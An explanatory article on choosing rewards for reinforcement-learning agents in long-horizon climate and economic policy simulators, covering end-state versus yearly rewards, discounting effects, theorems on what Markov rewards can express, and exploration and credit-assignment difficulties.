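# Choosing rewards for reinforcement learning on long-horizon policy problems: end-state rewards and yearly economic or environmental signals

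## Policy simulators, reinforcement learning and the choice of reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total numerical reward. Since the late 2010s, researchers have put such agents inside simulators of the climate, the economy or an epidemic to search for public policies that require sacrifices now for benefits decades later. The simulator computes the consequences of each action, but researchers have to define the reward. They can give a single reward at the end of the simulation for reaching a good state of the world, or a reward every simulated year, computed from a variable such as economic output, policy cost or atmospheric carbon.

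### The loop of state, action and reward

In the AYS model, a small climate-economy simulator, a reinforcement learning agent can play a government that picks one climate measure a year. At the start of each year, the agent observes three variables: the excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. It then chooses an action. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, gave their agent four options: no extra measure, a carbon tax and/or subsidies for renewables, a deliberate slowing of economic growth, or all of these measures at once. The simulator works out the state for the next year and returns it with a number, the reward. One run from the starting year to the stopping point is an episode. Training takes many episodes, and Strnad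 and colleagues allowed up to 10,000.

The agent does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward in year t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward fifty years away keeps about 61% of its value when γ = 0.99 but only about 8% when γ = 0.95. A designer who chooses 0.95 because training runs more smoothly therefore gives little weight to conditions fifty years from now, even if the reward function assigns them large rewards.

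In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. Economists use the same word for a rule that a government sets, such as a tax schedule, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists it among the terms that most need translating between the two fields. The two meanings are easy to confuse here because the agent plays a government. The difference between a policy and a reward is more important. "Tax carbon until renewables are cheap, then stop" is a policy, while "one point for every year in which carbon stays under the limit" is a reward, and it contains nothing about taxes. A person writes the reward before training starts, and training produces the policy. Rawat draws a related contrast with utility in economics, which analysts have to infer from people's choices. The reward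 of a simulated government doesn't have to be inferred, because a person stipulates it.

Strnad and colleagues used a method called Q-learning, which shows fairly plainly how a reward turns into a policy. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. After each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

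the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. A reward in year 60 therefore raises the estimate for the state in year 59, a later pass carries some of that value to year 58, and so on back to the decisions of year 1. Early in training the agent acts mostly at random. Later it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The weak spot is the random phase: if it never happens upon a reward, there is no value to carry back.

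### From integrated assessment model to learning environment

Most of these climate simulators are integrated assessment models (IAMs), which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. Economic activity produces emissions, which warm the planet, and in many of these models the warming damages the economy. The IAM Consortium's *What are IAMs* distinguishes cost-benefit models, which summarize mitigation and damages in a few aggregate cost functions, from process-based models, which represent sectors such as energy and land in much more detail.

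The most widely used cost-benefit model is DICE, which William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. In DICE, society can give up consumption today to cut emissions and so avoid damages later. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, set out the quantity that the latest version maximises:

W = Σ U(cₜ) · Lₜ · Πₜ, with U(c) = c¹⁻ᵠ / (1 − φ)

In each period t, c is consumption per person, L is population and Π is a discount factor. The parameter φ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* describes solving such a model with an iterative computer search for the paths of savings and emissions cuts that maximize the discounted sum. The search assumes perfect foresight, meaning that the future costs of mitigation and warming are known when each decision is made.

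W has the same form as the return G, with each period's population-weighted utility as the reward and Π in place of the powers of γ. The working-paper version of the model, described in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), discounts the welfare of later generations by 1% a year, which is a γ of about 0.99. (The 2024 version adds corrections for uncertainty and risk.) Barrage and Nordhaus call this rate a normative parameter, although they consider market interest rates when setting it. Climate economists were therefore choosing a reward for every period long before anyone trained an agent on one. Other objectives are possible, and *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* uses a modified DICE that meets a fixed temperature target at the lowest cost, whereas the standard model balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage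 from warming.

Strnad and colleagues wrote that integrated assessment models (IAMs) are "highly dependent on the choice of the target function", which is often not obvious and is left to the developers. They were describing conventional optimisation and offered reinforcement learning as another approach. But switching to reinforcement learning did not remove the dependence, since their agents took different paths through the simulator depending on which of two simple rewards they received.

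Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, list only two requirements for turning an IAM into a reinforcement-learning environment: a set of actions and access to the outputs of the running simulator. The actions can be changes to the model's parameters over time, such as investment or the rate at which a technology spreads. Any IAM that has been optimised already has an objective function, which can serve as the reward. *GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent example built around GCAM, a large model of energy, water, land, climate and the economy. A reset command puts the simulator in its 2025 state. Each step command takes a global carbon price, runs GCAM forward five years, and returns a reward and 22 numbers describing the result. After seven steps the simulated year is 2060.

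A solver of the DICE kind returns a schedule of how much abatement to do in each period, whereas a learning agent produces a policy, a rule for responding that still gives an answer if output in 2040 is lower than expected. Rudd-Jones and colleagues add that conventional solvers often rely on simplifying assumptions and local linear approximations, and tend to explore only part of the space of possible solutions. However, discussing RICE-N, a version of DICE's regional counterpart in which learning agents replace the solver, Rawat points out that the modeller can no longer certify that the solution is optimal or guarantee that a different random seed would give the same answer. When an agent produces a poor public policy, the modeller therefore cannot tell straight away whether the reward favoured it or training missed something better.

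### Sparse, dense, binary and end-state rewards

Four words describe most of the options, and the simulated government can illustrate all of them.

- A dense reward carries information at every step or nearly every step. Example: each year, the agent receives minus the excess carbon in the atmosphere.
- A sparse reward is zero at almost every step. Example: one point in the year when renewables first overtake fossil fuels, and nothing in any other year.
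- A binary reward takes only two values. Example: 1 for each year in which carbon stays below a limit and output stays above a floor, otherwise 0. Strnad and colleagues used this one and called it the survival reward.
- An end-state reward arrives only when the episode ends and depends on the state reached. Example: minus the excess carbon in the final year.

These terms can overlap because they describe different properties of a reward. "Binary" describes the values it can take, "end-state" describes when it arrives, and "sparse" and "dense" describe how often it gives the agent information. The survival reward is binary, but the agent receives a 1 in most years of a well-run episode. It is less informative than that frequency suggests, since a long run of 1s doesn't show how close the limit is. The final-carbon reward is an end-state reward but isn't binary. A reward of 1 for finishing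 in carbon-free growth and 0 for anything else is both, and this binary end-state reward is at the centre of the dispute over long-horizon public policy.

"Sparse" and "end-state" are not synonyms, though people often treat them as such. The renewables reward above is sparse, yet it may arrive in year 20 of an 80-year episode. An end-state reward in a long episode is sparse by number of rewards, but that count misses an important distinction. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates two kinds of sparsity. Spatial sparsity means that few actions earn a high reward, and temporal sparsity means that the reward comes only after a long sequence of actions. Either can occur without the other, so two equally late rewards can be very different to learn from. Minus-final-carbon gives each episode its own score, and slightly better decisions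 get a slightly better one. One point for carbon-free growth may give the same 0 to nearly every attempt an untrained agent makes.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory (2026)* reports experiments suggesting that the effect of an exploration bonus depends on more than how often rewards arrive. In three test tasks with equally infrequent rewards, the same bonus amplified, evened out or cancelled the differences between network architectures, depending on the task.

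A designer can also combine yearly and end-state rewards. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation (2026)*, each agent receives a yearly reward equal to the negative sum of its climate damages and policy costs, and the final reward also includes a further 15 years of projected damages. Without this addition, an agent could stop protecting the climate near the end of the episode and avoid any penalty for damages that occur after it ends.

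Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe a trade-off between two main types of reward in a position paper presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems in 2025 and revised in February 2026. They write that rewards can be more abstract than the objective functions of conventional optimisation. A binary reward for reaching a certain end state can encode complex aims such as sustainability and equity, but it may mask important nuances of the underlying simulation. For example, two governments that both reach carbon-free growth receive the same reward, even if one went through a twenty-year depression to get there. The other type is a rich signal tied directly to a normalised economic or environmental variable, which commits the agent to whatever variable the modeller picked.

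Even then, they warn, the agent may collect many poor rewards in a row before a good outcome appears, as with strict legislation. Suppose legislation loses one point a year for ten years and then, if the government has kept it up throughout, gains two points a year for forty. The full course is worth 70 points before discounting, while giving up after three years is worth minus 3 and doing nothing is worth 0. An agent that chooses at random between legislating and not legislating will get through the ten bad years about once in a thousand tries, and on most of the others it will see only that legislation loses points. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a deep exploration problem, and giving the agent a reward every year does not remove it.

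Rudd-Jones and colleagues offer no experimental evidence for either half of the dilemma. The claim about equity also needs qualifying, because a binary reward reflects only the criteria used to define a good end state. The AYS model has no variable for income distribution, so no end state defined in that model can account for equity.

### Three jobs for one number

In this dilemma, the worry about masked nuance concerns which outcomes receive a higher reward, while the worry about a long run of bad years concerns whether the agent will ever find the better outcome. Much of the disagreement over rewards is easier to follow once these two questions are separated from each other and from a third, how to judge the result afterwards.

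Economists think of a reward as a way to rank outcomes. The total reward over an episode orders every possible history of the simulated world from worst to best. Barrage and Nordhaus write that the welfare function in DICE "ranks different paths of consumption". A ranking can be clear and still be one that few people would accept. For example, the survival reward scores a prosperous world the same as one barely above the output floor, provided both stay inside the limits for the same number of years.

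How well a reward guides learning is separate from how clearly it defines success, because two rewards can have the same best policy but differ greatly in how soon an agent finds it. A reward of one point for carbon-free growth defines success clearly, but an agent that never achieves such growth in the random phase of training will learn nothing from thousands of episodes, since all of them score 0.

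The measure of success after training can differ from the reward. Strnad and colleagues counted a test run as successful if the agent, starting from the current state of the world, reached a region where the system would stay safe even if management stopped. Neither of their rewards is defined in terms of that region. The GCAM-Gym reward subtracts a penalty for every five-year period in which the temperature exceeds 1.5°C, but success is defined as 2°C or less in 2060, and the reward has no threshold at 2°C. Zhang and colleagues therefore note that the cheapest policy that meets the target may not have the highest return.

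Comparing rewards requires a separate common measure, because an agent rewarded for avoided carbon and one rewarded for output earn returns in different units that can't be meaningfully compared. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of episodes that reach the desired end state. This measure is biased towards agents trained on an end-state reward. If an agent receives 1 point for reaching the desired state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, its average return equals the success rate, so it is trained on the same quantity used to evaluate it. If an agent trained on a yearly reward still achieves a higher success rate, the yearly reward probably guided learning better, but the result doesn't show whether that reward ranks outcomes better. The success rate also ignores everything that happened before the final state, which is where Rudd-Jones and colleagues feared that nuance would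 be lost.

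## Theory: what an end-state reward expresses and what it leaves out

### Success probability and arrival time

Discounting breaks the match between a 1-or-0 end-state reward and the success rate. Call the acceptable end states the goal set, and let T be the year in which an episode ends, because the simulated world has either entered the goal set or failed for good. All rewards before year T are zero, so only one term of the return remains:

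G = γᵀ · 1{success}

The symbol 1{success} equals 1 if the final state is in the goal set and 0 if it isn't. Chance events in the simulator are outside the agent's control, so it maximises the average of G over all the ways an episode could go. With γ = 1, the factor γᵀ is always 1, and the average of a quantity that equals 1 on every success and 0 on every failure is the probability of success. With γ below 1, the average is

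E[G] = p · E[γᵀ | success]

where p is the probability of success and the other factor is the average discount among successful episodes. A late success now counts for less than an early one, even if the designer had no view about speed.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the two factors combine for language models that earn 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Each token (a word or part of a word) is a time step. For γ very close to 1,

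E[G] ≈ p · (1 − (1 − γ) · L)

where L is the average arrival time of successful episodes. An agent with such a γ maximises its chance of success first, and speed only decides between policies that succeed equally often. How close to 1 is close enough depends on the problem, and Ayoub and colleagues call the threshold the Blackwell discount factor. On the timescale of climate policy, 0.99 may not be close at all. For a certain success at year 120 the approximation gives −0.2, while the exact value is about 0.30.

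### A gamble at year 40

Suppose a simulated government can take one of two routes to carbon-free growth. A crash programme has a 60% chance of succeeding in year 40, and otherwise fails permanently that year. A gradual programme is certain to succeed, but not until year 120.

| Reward and discount factor | Crash programme | Gradual programme | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, γ = 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Gradual |
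| 1 for success, γ = 0.99 | 0.60 × 0.67 ≈ 0.40 | 0.30 | Crash |
| 1 for success, −1 for failure, γ = 0.99 | (0.60 − 0.40) × 0.67 ≈ 0.13 | 0.30 | Gradual |

With γ = 0.99 and no penalty, the agent accepts a 40% chance of permanent failure to arrive 80 years sooner. Since 0.99⁸⁰ is about 0.45, it would accept any gamble that saves 80 years and has a better than 45% chance of working. The choice in this example flips at a γ of roughly 0.9936, so 0.99 and 0.995 lead to opposite public policies, even though a designer might regard both as hardly any discounting.

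*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) treats discounting as a random stopping time, which makes the gamble look less perverse. On this reading, an agent with γ = 0.99 acts as if the whole enterprise had a 1% chance each year of ending with nothing. A world with that hazard has only a 30% chance of lasting 120 years, so the crash programme is the better bet. But this justifies 0.99 only for someone who believes in the hazard, and a designer who picked the number to make training run smoothly probably doesn't.

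The gamble also depends on the reward arriving as soon as the agent reaches the goal. If every episode runs to 2100 and the agent earns 1 for being in the goal set in that year, T is the same for all policies. γᵀ then shrinks every return equally, and the agent prefers the policy most likely to succeed, regardless of γ.

Penalising failure is another remedy. Under the 0/1 reward, an agent that fails permanently loses only the reward it would have received for success. A penalty of 1 at year 40 lowers the value of the crash programme to about 0.13 and reverses the choice, as would any penalty above about 0.38.

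Discounting also shrinks penalties. A penalty of −1 for a disaster is worth −0.67 today if the disaster comes in year 40, −0.30 in year 120 and −0.13 in year 200, so postponing a disaster raises the return even if nothing else improves. An agent whose only reward is this penalty would choose certain collapse in year 120 (worth −0.30) over a 50% chance of collapse in year 40 with permanent safety otherwise (worth −0.33). People might well value the extra 80 years, but this reward doesn't measure what happens during them.

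Costs on the way to a goal can produce the same procrastination. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) studies agents that must first maximise the probability of reaching a target and then, among the policies that do so, minimise discounted cost. It proves that a best policy may not exist. For example, suppose a government can reach the goal at any time by paying a one-off cost of 100, and waiting is free. Paying after n years has a discounted cost of 100 × 0.99ⁿ, so waiting another year is always cheaper, but a government that never pays never reaches the goal. With a deadline, the best policy is to pay at the last possible moment.

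### Several aims in one goal set

A goal set can include a condition on every variable in the simulator. For example, a designer could require that in the final year warming is at most 2°C, income per person is at least $15,000 and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, is at most 0.35. The reward is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A large part of the appeal is that the designer doesn't have to decide how many dollars a tenth of a degree is worth, as they would before training with a weighted sum of the three variables.

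The price of avoiding it is that many very different histories earn the same reward. Here are four invented 80-year paths:

| Path | Cumulative climate damage | Average yearly consumption per person | Final warming, income and Gini | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cuts | $50 trillion | $19,000 | 1.7°C, $26,000, 0.32 | 1 |
| Late rescue | $240 trillion | $18,000 | 1.99°C, $22,000, 0.34 | 1 |
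| Long depression | $40 trillion | $8,000 | 1.6°C, $15,100, 0.35 | 1 |
| Near miss | $55 trillion | $21,000 | 2.01°C, $30,000, 0.30 | 0 |

An undiscounted agent is indifferent between the first three paths, so which one it follows depends on arbitrary details of training. An agent that collects its reward on arrival and discounts it prefers the fastest path. That could easily be the depression, because a shrinking economy cuts emissions quickly.

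The near miss is the richest and most equal of the four outcomes, yet it receives the same reward as a world that has warmed by 5°C. The agent would choose a 1% chance of the long depression over a guaranteed near miss. Few people would make that choice, but it follows from maximising the probability of ending in the goal set.

In a simulator without randomness, the agent has no reason to leave a safety margin, such as ending at 1.7°C rather than 1.99°C. Random shocks give it a reason, because a policy that aims for 1.99°C will often miss. But the margin it learns fits the noise in the simulator, which may be much smaller than the uncertainty about the real climate.

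In some tasks, the reward should ignore everything but the end state. Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025) points out that chess players care about protecting the queen only as far as it helps them win, so a reward of 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other position matches exactly what they want. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero trained on a reward of this kind, and *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) lists "playing safe when ahead" among the abilities it developed in Go. A program rewarded more for bigger wins would have had less reason to play safe. Public policy is different because people live through the intermediate states, and a lost decade of income harms them even if the country later recovers.

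A designer can make an end-state reward reflect some of the missing history. If the simulator keeps a running total of climate damage, the goal set can include a ceiling on that total of, say, $100 trillion, so that the late rescue no longer succeeds. However, each extra ceiling adds another sharp threshold and makes the goal set harder to reach.

A designer can instead give rewards along the way, but Van Roy warns against rewarding means as if they were ends. In a three-state example, the agent usually waits a long time in an ordinary state, then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and then collects a large reward M at the goal before starting again. Suppose the designer gives a reward of M/20 in the intermediate state because reaching it is a good sign. If M is large enough and the waits are long enough, the best policy under the altered reward is to stay in the intermediate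 state forever. Under the true reward, that policy earns −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average. A yearly bonus for having an energy transition under way would carry the same risk, because finishing the transition would end the bonus. Lost consumption is safer to penalise each year because it is bad in itself. Atmospheric carbon is closer to a means, since people mind it mostly for the damage it does.

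### Whether one number can express any goal

The claim that a binary reward can encode sustainability and equity is a special case of the reward hypothesis. This hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The best-known recent argument over reward is about a related proposal. Silver and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included Sutton, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception, memory and planning, so the group sees no need for a separate objective for each ability. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called this proposal "so vague as to be almost meaningless".

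For someone designing a reward for a climate simulator, whether one number can represent what a government wants matters much more than whether reward can produce intelligence. Silver and colleagues also took a position on this, writing that a scalar reward, meaning a single number, can capture a weighted mix of objectives, different trade-offs between the present and the future, and a preference for or against risk.

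Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations leave out some reasonable compromises. For example, three public policies might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) out of 10 for climate and income. If climate has weight w and income has weight 1 − w, the first two policies have weighted totals of 10w and 10(1 − w). At least one of these is always 5 or more, while the balanced policy always totals 4, so no choice of weights will select it.

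A goal set that requires at least 4 on both measures selects the balanced policy. The resulting reward is still a scalar, but it isn't a weighted sum, so the objection applies mainly to yearly rewards that add up weighted indicators. This is a theoretical advantage of end-state rewards, and probably the best argument for them in public policy.

Vamplew and colleagues also made a practical argument that applies to both kinds of reward. The people who specify a reward are unlikely to get it right the first time, and priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues would therefore keep the objectives separate, have the agent learn policies for many possible trade-offs, and let a responsible person choose among them and revise the choice later. An agent with a single-number reward can explain a decision only by reporting that the decision had the highest value.

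### A task that no Markov reward captures

All the rewards discussed so far are Markov rewards, meaning they depend only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. Their simplest convincing example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state.

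Here is a version with a government. It has to impose a one-off levy in exactly one of two years, and either year will do. Skipping the levy in both years raises no money, and imposing it twice breaks a promise. The state records which year it is and nothing else. Let the rewards in year 1 be a for imposing the levy and b for not imposing it, and in year 2 let them be c and d. The four possible returns are:

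- levy in year 1 only: a + γd (acceptable)
- levy in year 2 only: b + γc (acceptable)
- levy in both years: a + γc (unacceptable)
- levy in neither year: b + γd (unacceptable)

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable courses score higher than both unacceptable ones. This is because the levy in year 2 is good or bad depending on what happened in year 1, but its reward has to be the same in either case.

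Adding a variable to the state that records whether the government has already imposed the levy solves the problem. A reward of 1 at the end for exactly one levy is then enough. Similarly, a Markov reward given only in the final year can reflect the cumulative damage in the table of paths only if the final state contains the total.

Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried in small environments. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that there is none. Finally, they showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both, which is a problem for anyone unsure which climate model is right.

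### The conditions for a Markov reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a Markov reward exists exactly when the designer's preferences over possible histories satisfy five axioms. The theorem has a computer-checked version in the proof language Lean. Four of the axioms come from standard expected-utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth is new and concerns time. Roughly, putting the same step before each of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them by some factor, but must not reverse their order. The levy task violates this axiom because a levy in year 1 reverses the order of the two options in year 2.

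Limits on risk can violate a different axiom, independence. Suppose a government wants the highest income it can get while keeping the chance of passing 3°C at or below 5%. Plan A has a 4% chance of passing 3°C. Plan B brings in more money but has an 8% chance, so the government prefers A. If a coin toss then decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead or is replaced by a third, riskless plan, the overall risks fall to 2% and 4%. Both are within the limit, so the government now prefers B. The independence axiom rules out this kind of reversal, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can break it. Someone committed to expected-utility theory would conclude that the 5% limit is incoherent, but a minister would more likely see it as an ordinary target, and it is hard to say that the minister is simply mistaken.

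Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that when a goal depends on the expected returns of several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of those expected returns. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore can't express the goals of maximising the worst-performing objective, putting objectives in strict order of priority, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a floor. The paper also found a similar limit for risk aversion. A designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, but a Markov reward generally can't express such a preference about the total return, so Silver and colleagues' remark about risk-averse attitudes holds only if the state includes the total return so far.

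Skalse and Abate also considered goals about what an agent could have done, such as always being able to return to the starting state. A climate equivalent is keeping a return to 1.5°C possible, whether or not anyone attempts it. Standard rewards typically can't express these goals either.

In later work, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes an approach that adds a "stock" to the agent's decision-making, which allows goals such as keeping a total within a range, as in a carbon budget. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives work like minimum requirements on expected outcomes, and that no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent such requirements. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recommends eliminating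 the reward function.

Adding variables to a policy simulator's state handles many of these cases, including the levy, cumulative damage and a carbon budget, but not the 5% limit. That limit applies across all possible episodes, and no variable within one episode can record how often the others pass 3°C. A designer who wants such a limit needs an algorithm that enforces it separately, or has to settle for a penalty on passing 3°C and adjust it until the risk is acceptable.

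### Optimal policies and trained agents

All these results concern which policies earn the highest return, not whether training will find them. Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside the effect of reward on learning. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs and accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

The calculation for the gamble assumed that the agent knew both programmes' success probabilities, but an agent in training has to discover them. An agent that starts by acting at random may complete the crash programme now and then but never carry the gradual programme through to year 120. It could then settle on the crash programme even with γ = 1, where the gradual one is clearly better in theory.

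Skalse and Abate give a related reason for caring about more than the best policy. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal, so making the right policy optimal is a weak test of a reward. In complex environments, training usually stops short of the optimum, and the designer then depends on how the reward ranks imperfect policies. A binary end-state reward ranks them by their chance of success, which is useful as long as those chances differ. It gives every policy that never succeeds the same value, whether that policy always ends in the near miss or always ends at 5°C.

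In very small problems, trained agents come close to what theory predicts. Abel and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent in a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. They wanted the agent to learn either of two extremely cautious policies, which never step towards the fire and rely on slips to make progress. With a reward designed by their algorithm, the agent quickly learned one of the two. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that were close to the cautious ones but not the same, which the researchers attribute to the usual reward making different policies optimal. A grid of twelve cells is also far easier to explore at random than a public policy problem that spans eighty years.

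## Theory: learning from a late signal and adding earlier ones safely

An agent rewarded only in the final year has to solve two problems. Exploration means reaching a rewarded end state at least once, and credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions were responsible for the reward. Sparse rewards can cause both, but the problems can grow at very different rates as episodes get longer, and they have different remedies.

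### One decision among eighty years of noise

Credit assignment is hard because, as *SpikeCredit* (2026) explains, many step-by-step accounts are compatible with the same final outcome. Suppose a simulated government taxes carbon in year 3, subsidises renewables in year 10, cuts its research budget in year 30 and finishes in carbon-free growth. The final reward of 1 would be the same whether the tax alone produced that outcome, the subsidy alone produced it, or the budget cut nearly prevented it. The agent can distinguish these accounts only by comparing many episodes.

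A small diagnostic task called the umbrella problem isolates this difficulty. In the version that *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021) describes, the agent decides whether to take an umbrella and then passes through a chain of unrelated states, each of which gives a random reward of 1 or −1. At the end it receives 1 if the decision was right and −1 if it was wrong. Exploration is easy because every episode reaches the final reward, but the random rewards make the decision's effect hard to detect. Over 80 states, their sum has a standard deviation of about 9, while the final rewards for the right and wrong decisions differ by only 2.

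An agent that only compared average returns would need about 160 tries of each choice before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Doubling the length of the chain would double the number of tries. In its simplest form, Q-learning passes value back one year at a time, so it needs about 80 successful episodes before any value reaches year 1. Both methods are feasible when training allows 10,000 episodes, as it did for Strnad and colleagues.

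The two problems can also make each other worse. *EUBRL* (2025) introduces a test called LazyChain, in which the agent starts in the middle of a chain and receives a penalty of 1 for every step. The reward at the left end exactly offsets the penalties for getting there, so the whole trip earns 0, the same as standing still. An agent that looks only at totals can't distinguish an episode in which nothing happened from one with many penalties and one large reward. A simulated government could likewise treat a costly reform that only just pays for itself as equivalent to doing nothing, and so never build on it.

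### Deep Sea

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses an example called Deep Sea to show how badly exploration can go. The agent starts in the top-left cell of an N-by-N grid and moves down one row at every step, going either left or right. It can open a chest in the bottom-right corner only by moving right every time. The chest holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. Each move right along the diagonal carries a penalty of 0.01/N, which adds up to 0.01 over the full trip, so the best possible return is 0.99. The agent doesn't know in advance which of its two actions moves it right in any given cell.

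If each of N two-way choices must be right, random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is about one in a million for N = 20 and about one in 10²⁴ for eighty yearly decisions. The probability falls faster when each decision has more options. The government in the AYS model has four options, so if it had to pick one particular option ten years in a row, random play would succeed about once in a million episodes.

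The penalty for moving right is tiny, but it is the only feedback the agent gets before it reaches the chest, so an agent that follows it moves left, away from the chest. Feedback at nearly every step doesn't help when it favours the wrong action, as with the strict legislation described earlier, which loses points for ten years before it gains any.

How long the agent takes to learn depends enormously on how it explores:

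| Exploration method | What the agent does | Expected episodes to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pure exploitation | Always takes the action with the highest current estimate | Unlimited |
| Dithering | Does the same, but with random deviations | Grows like 2ᴺ |
| Myopic exploration | Tries an action only if it looks valuable or will teach something immediately | Unlimited |
| Optimism | Assumes the best about anything it hasn't yet seen | Proportional to N |
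| Randomised value functions | Draws one plausible set of values before each episode and acts on it | Proportional to N |

The optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise. It moves right wherever it knows how to, and in each episode it learns how to move right in at least one more cell, so it needs at most 50 episodes on a grid of size 50. The randomised agent expects treasure in about half of its episodes and needs at most about twice as many. The myopic agent fails because, once it knows what both actions do in the first cell, moving right lowers its reward and teaches it nothing immediately. Osband and colleagues use the term deep exploration for methods that accept losses over several steps to learn something later.

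Dithering is still the most widely used method, largely because it is simple and takes little computation. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) ran three standard agents for 10,000 episodes on grids of size 10 to 50. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which was developed for efficient exploration, coped with the larger grids. The gradual shift from random to greedy actions described earlier for Q-learning is a form of dithering, and some agents have failed to learn from a sparse reward in the AYS model.

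Few real policy problems are as strict as Deep Sea, where one wrong move ruins the episode. For example, a government might reach carbon-free growth if it chooses strict measures in at least 60 of 80 years, in any order. If it chooses by coin toss each year, it will succeed in about one of 230,000 episodes. If 50 strict years are enough, it will succeed in about one of 60. The difficulty of exploration therefore depends on how far successful policies are from a random agent's behavior, as well as on the length of the episode.

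Letting an agent decide less often is also a simple way to make a late reward easier to find, although the resulting policy will react more slowly to shocks. If the government decides every four years and 15 of its 20 decisions have to be strict, the required share is still 75%, but a coin-tossing government now succeeds about once in 48 episodes. The chance is higher because the share of strict decisions varies more around half when there are fewer random choices.

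### Rare in space or late in time

Vastola and Rajan worked out the separate effects of spatial and temporal sparsity in a mathematical model. The agent has to catch a target in a space with D dimensions. It observes some information about the target, commits to a sequence of M velocities, and ends up wherever they carry it. Its return has two parts:

G = −(cost of effort at each step) + (reward for finishing close to the target)

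The second part is almost zero unless the agent finishes within about 1/√κ of the target. A larger κ shrinks the rewarded area around the target, and the agent must make more decisions before the reward when M is larger.

Let d be the agent's initial distance from the target, measured in units of the target's effective size (which includes the spread of the agent's own random exploration). When d is large, learning time grows roughly like

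e^(d²/2) / d²

Starting six units away rather than four makes learning about 9,000 times slower. At that distance nearly every attempt earns almost the same reward, so the agent gets very little information about which way to adjust. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but it doesn't grow with the number of time steps.

The dimension result suggests caution about goal sets with many conditions. A goal with conditions on warming, income and inequality is a smaller target than one with a condition on warming alone, and an untrained agent may miss it in more ways. This is an analogy, since Vastola and Rajan studied movement through space, not economies.

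In this model, a late reward adds only a comparatively short second phase of learning. The agent first learns to reach the target by some wasteful path, then straightens the path to save effort. In the second phase, the remaining error shrinks exponentially however many steps there are, at a rate proportional to the weight on effort. A 0/1 end-state reward has no effort term, so it gives the agent no reason to straighten the path, and the agent may keep whatever wasteful path it found first.

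Several assumptions stand behind the finding that delay is nearly harmless:

- The agent chooses its whole sequence of moves at the start and can't react along the way.
- Each time step has its own separate parameters, and the policy is linear.
- The learning equation describes average updates over many episodes, so it leaves out the random variation that made the umbrella decision hard to credit.
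- The spread of the agent's initial endpoints stays the same as the number of steps grows.

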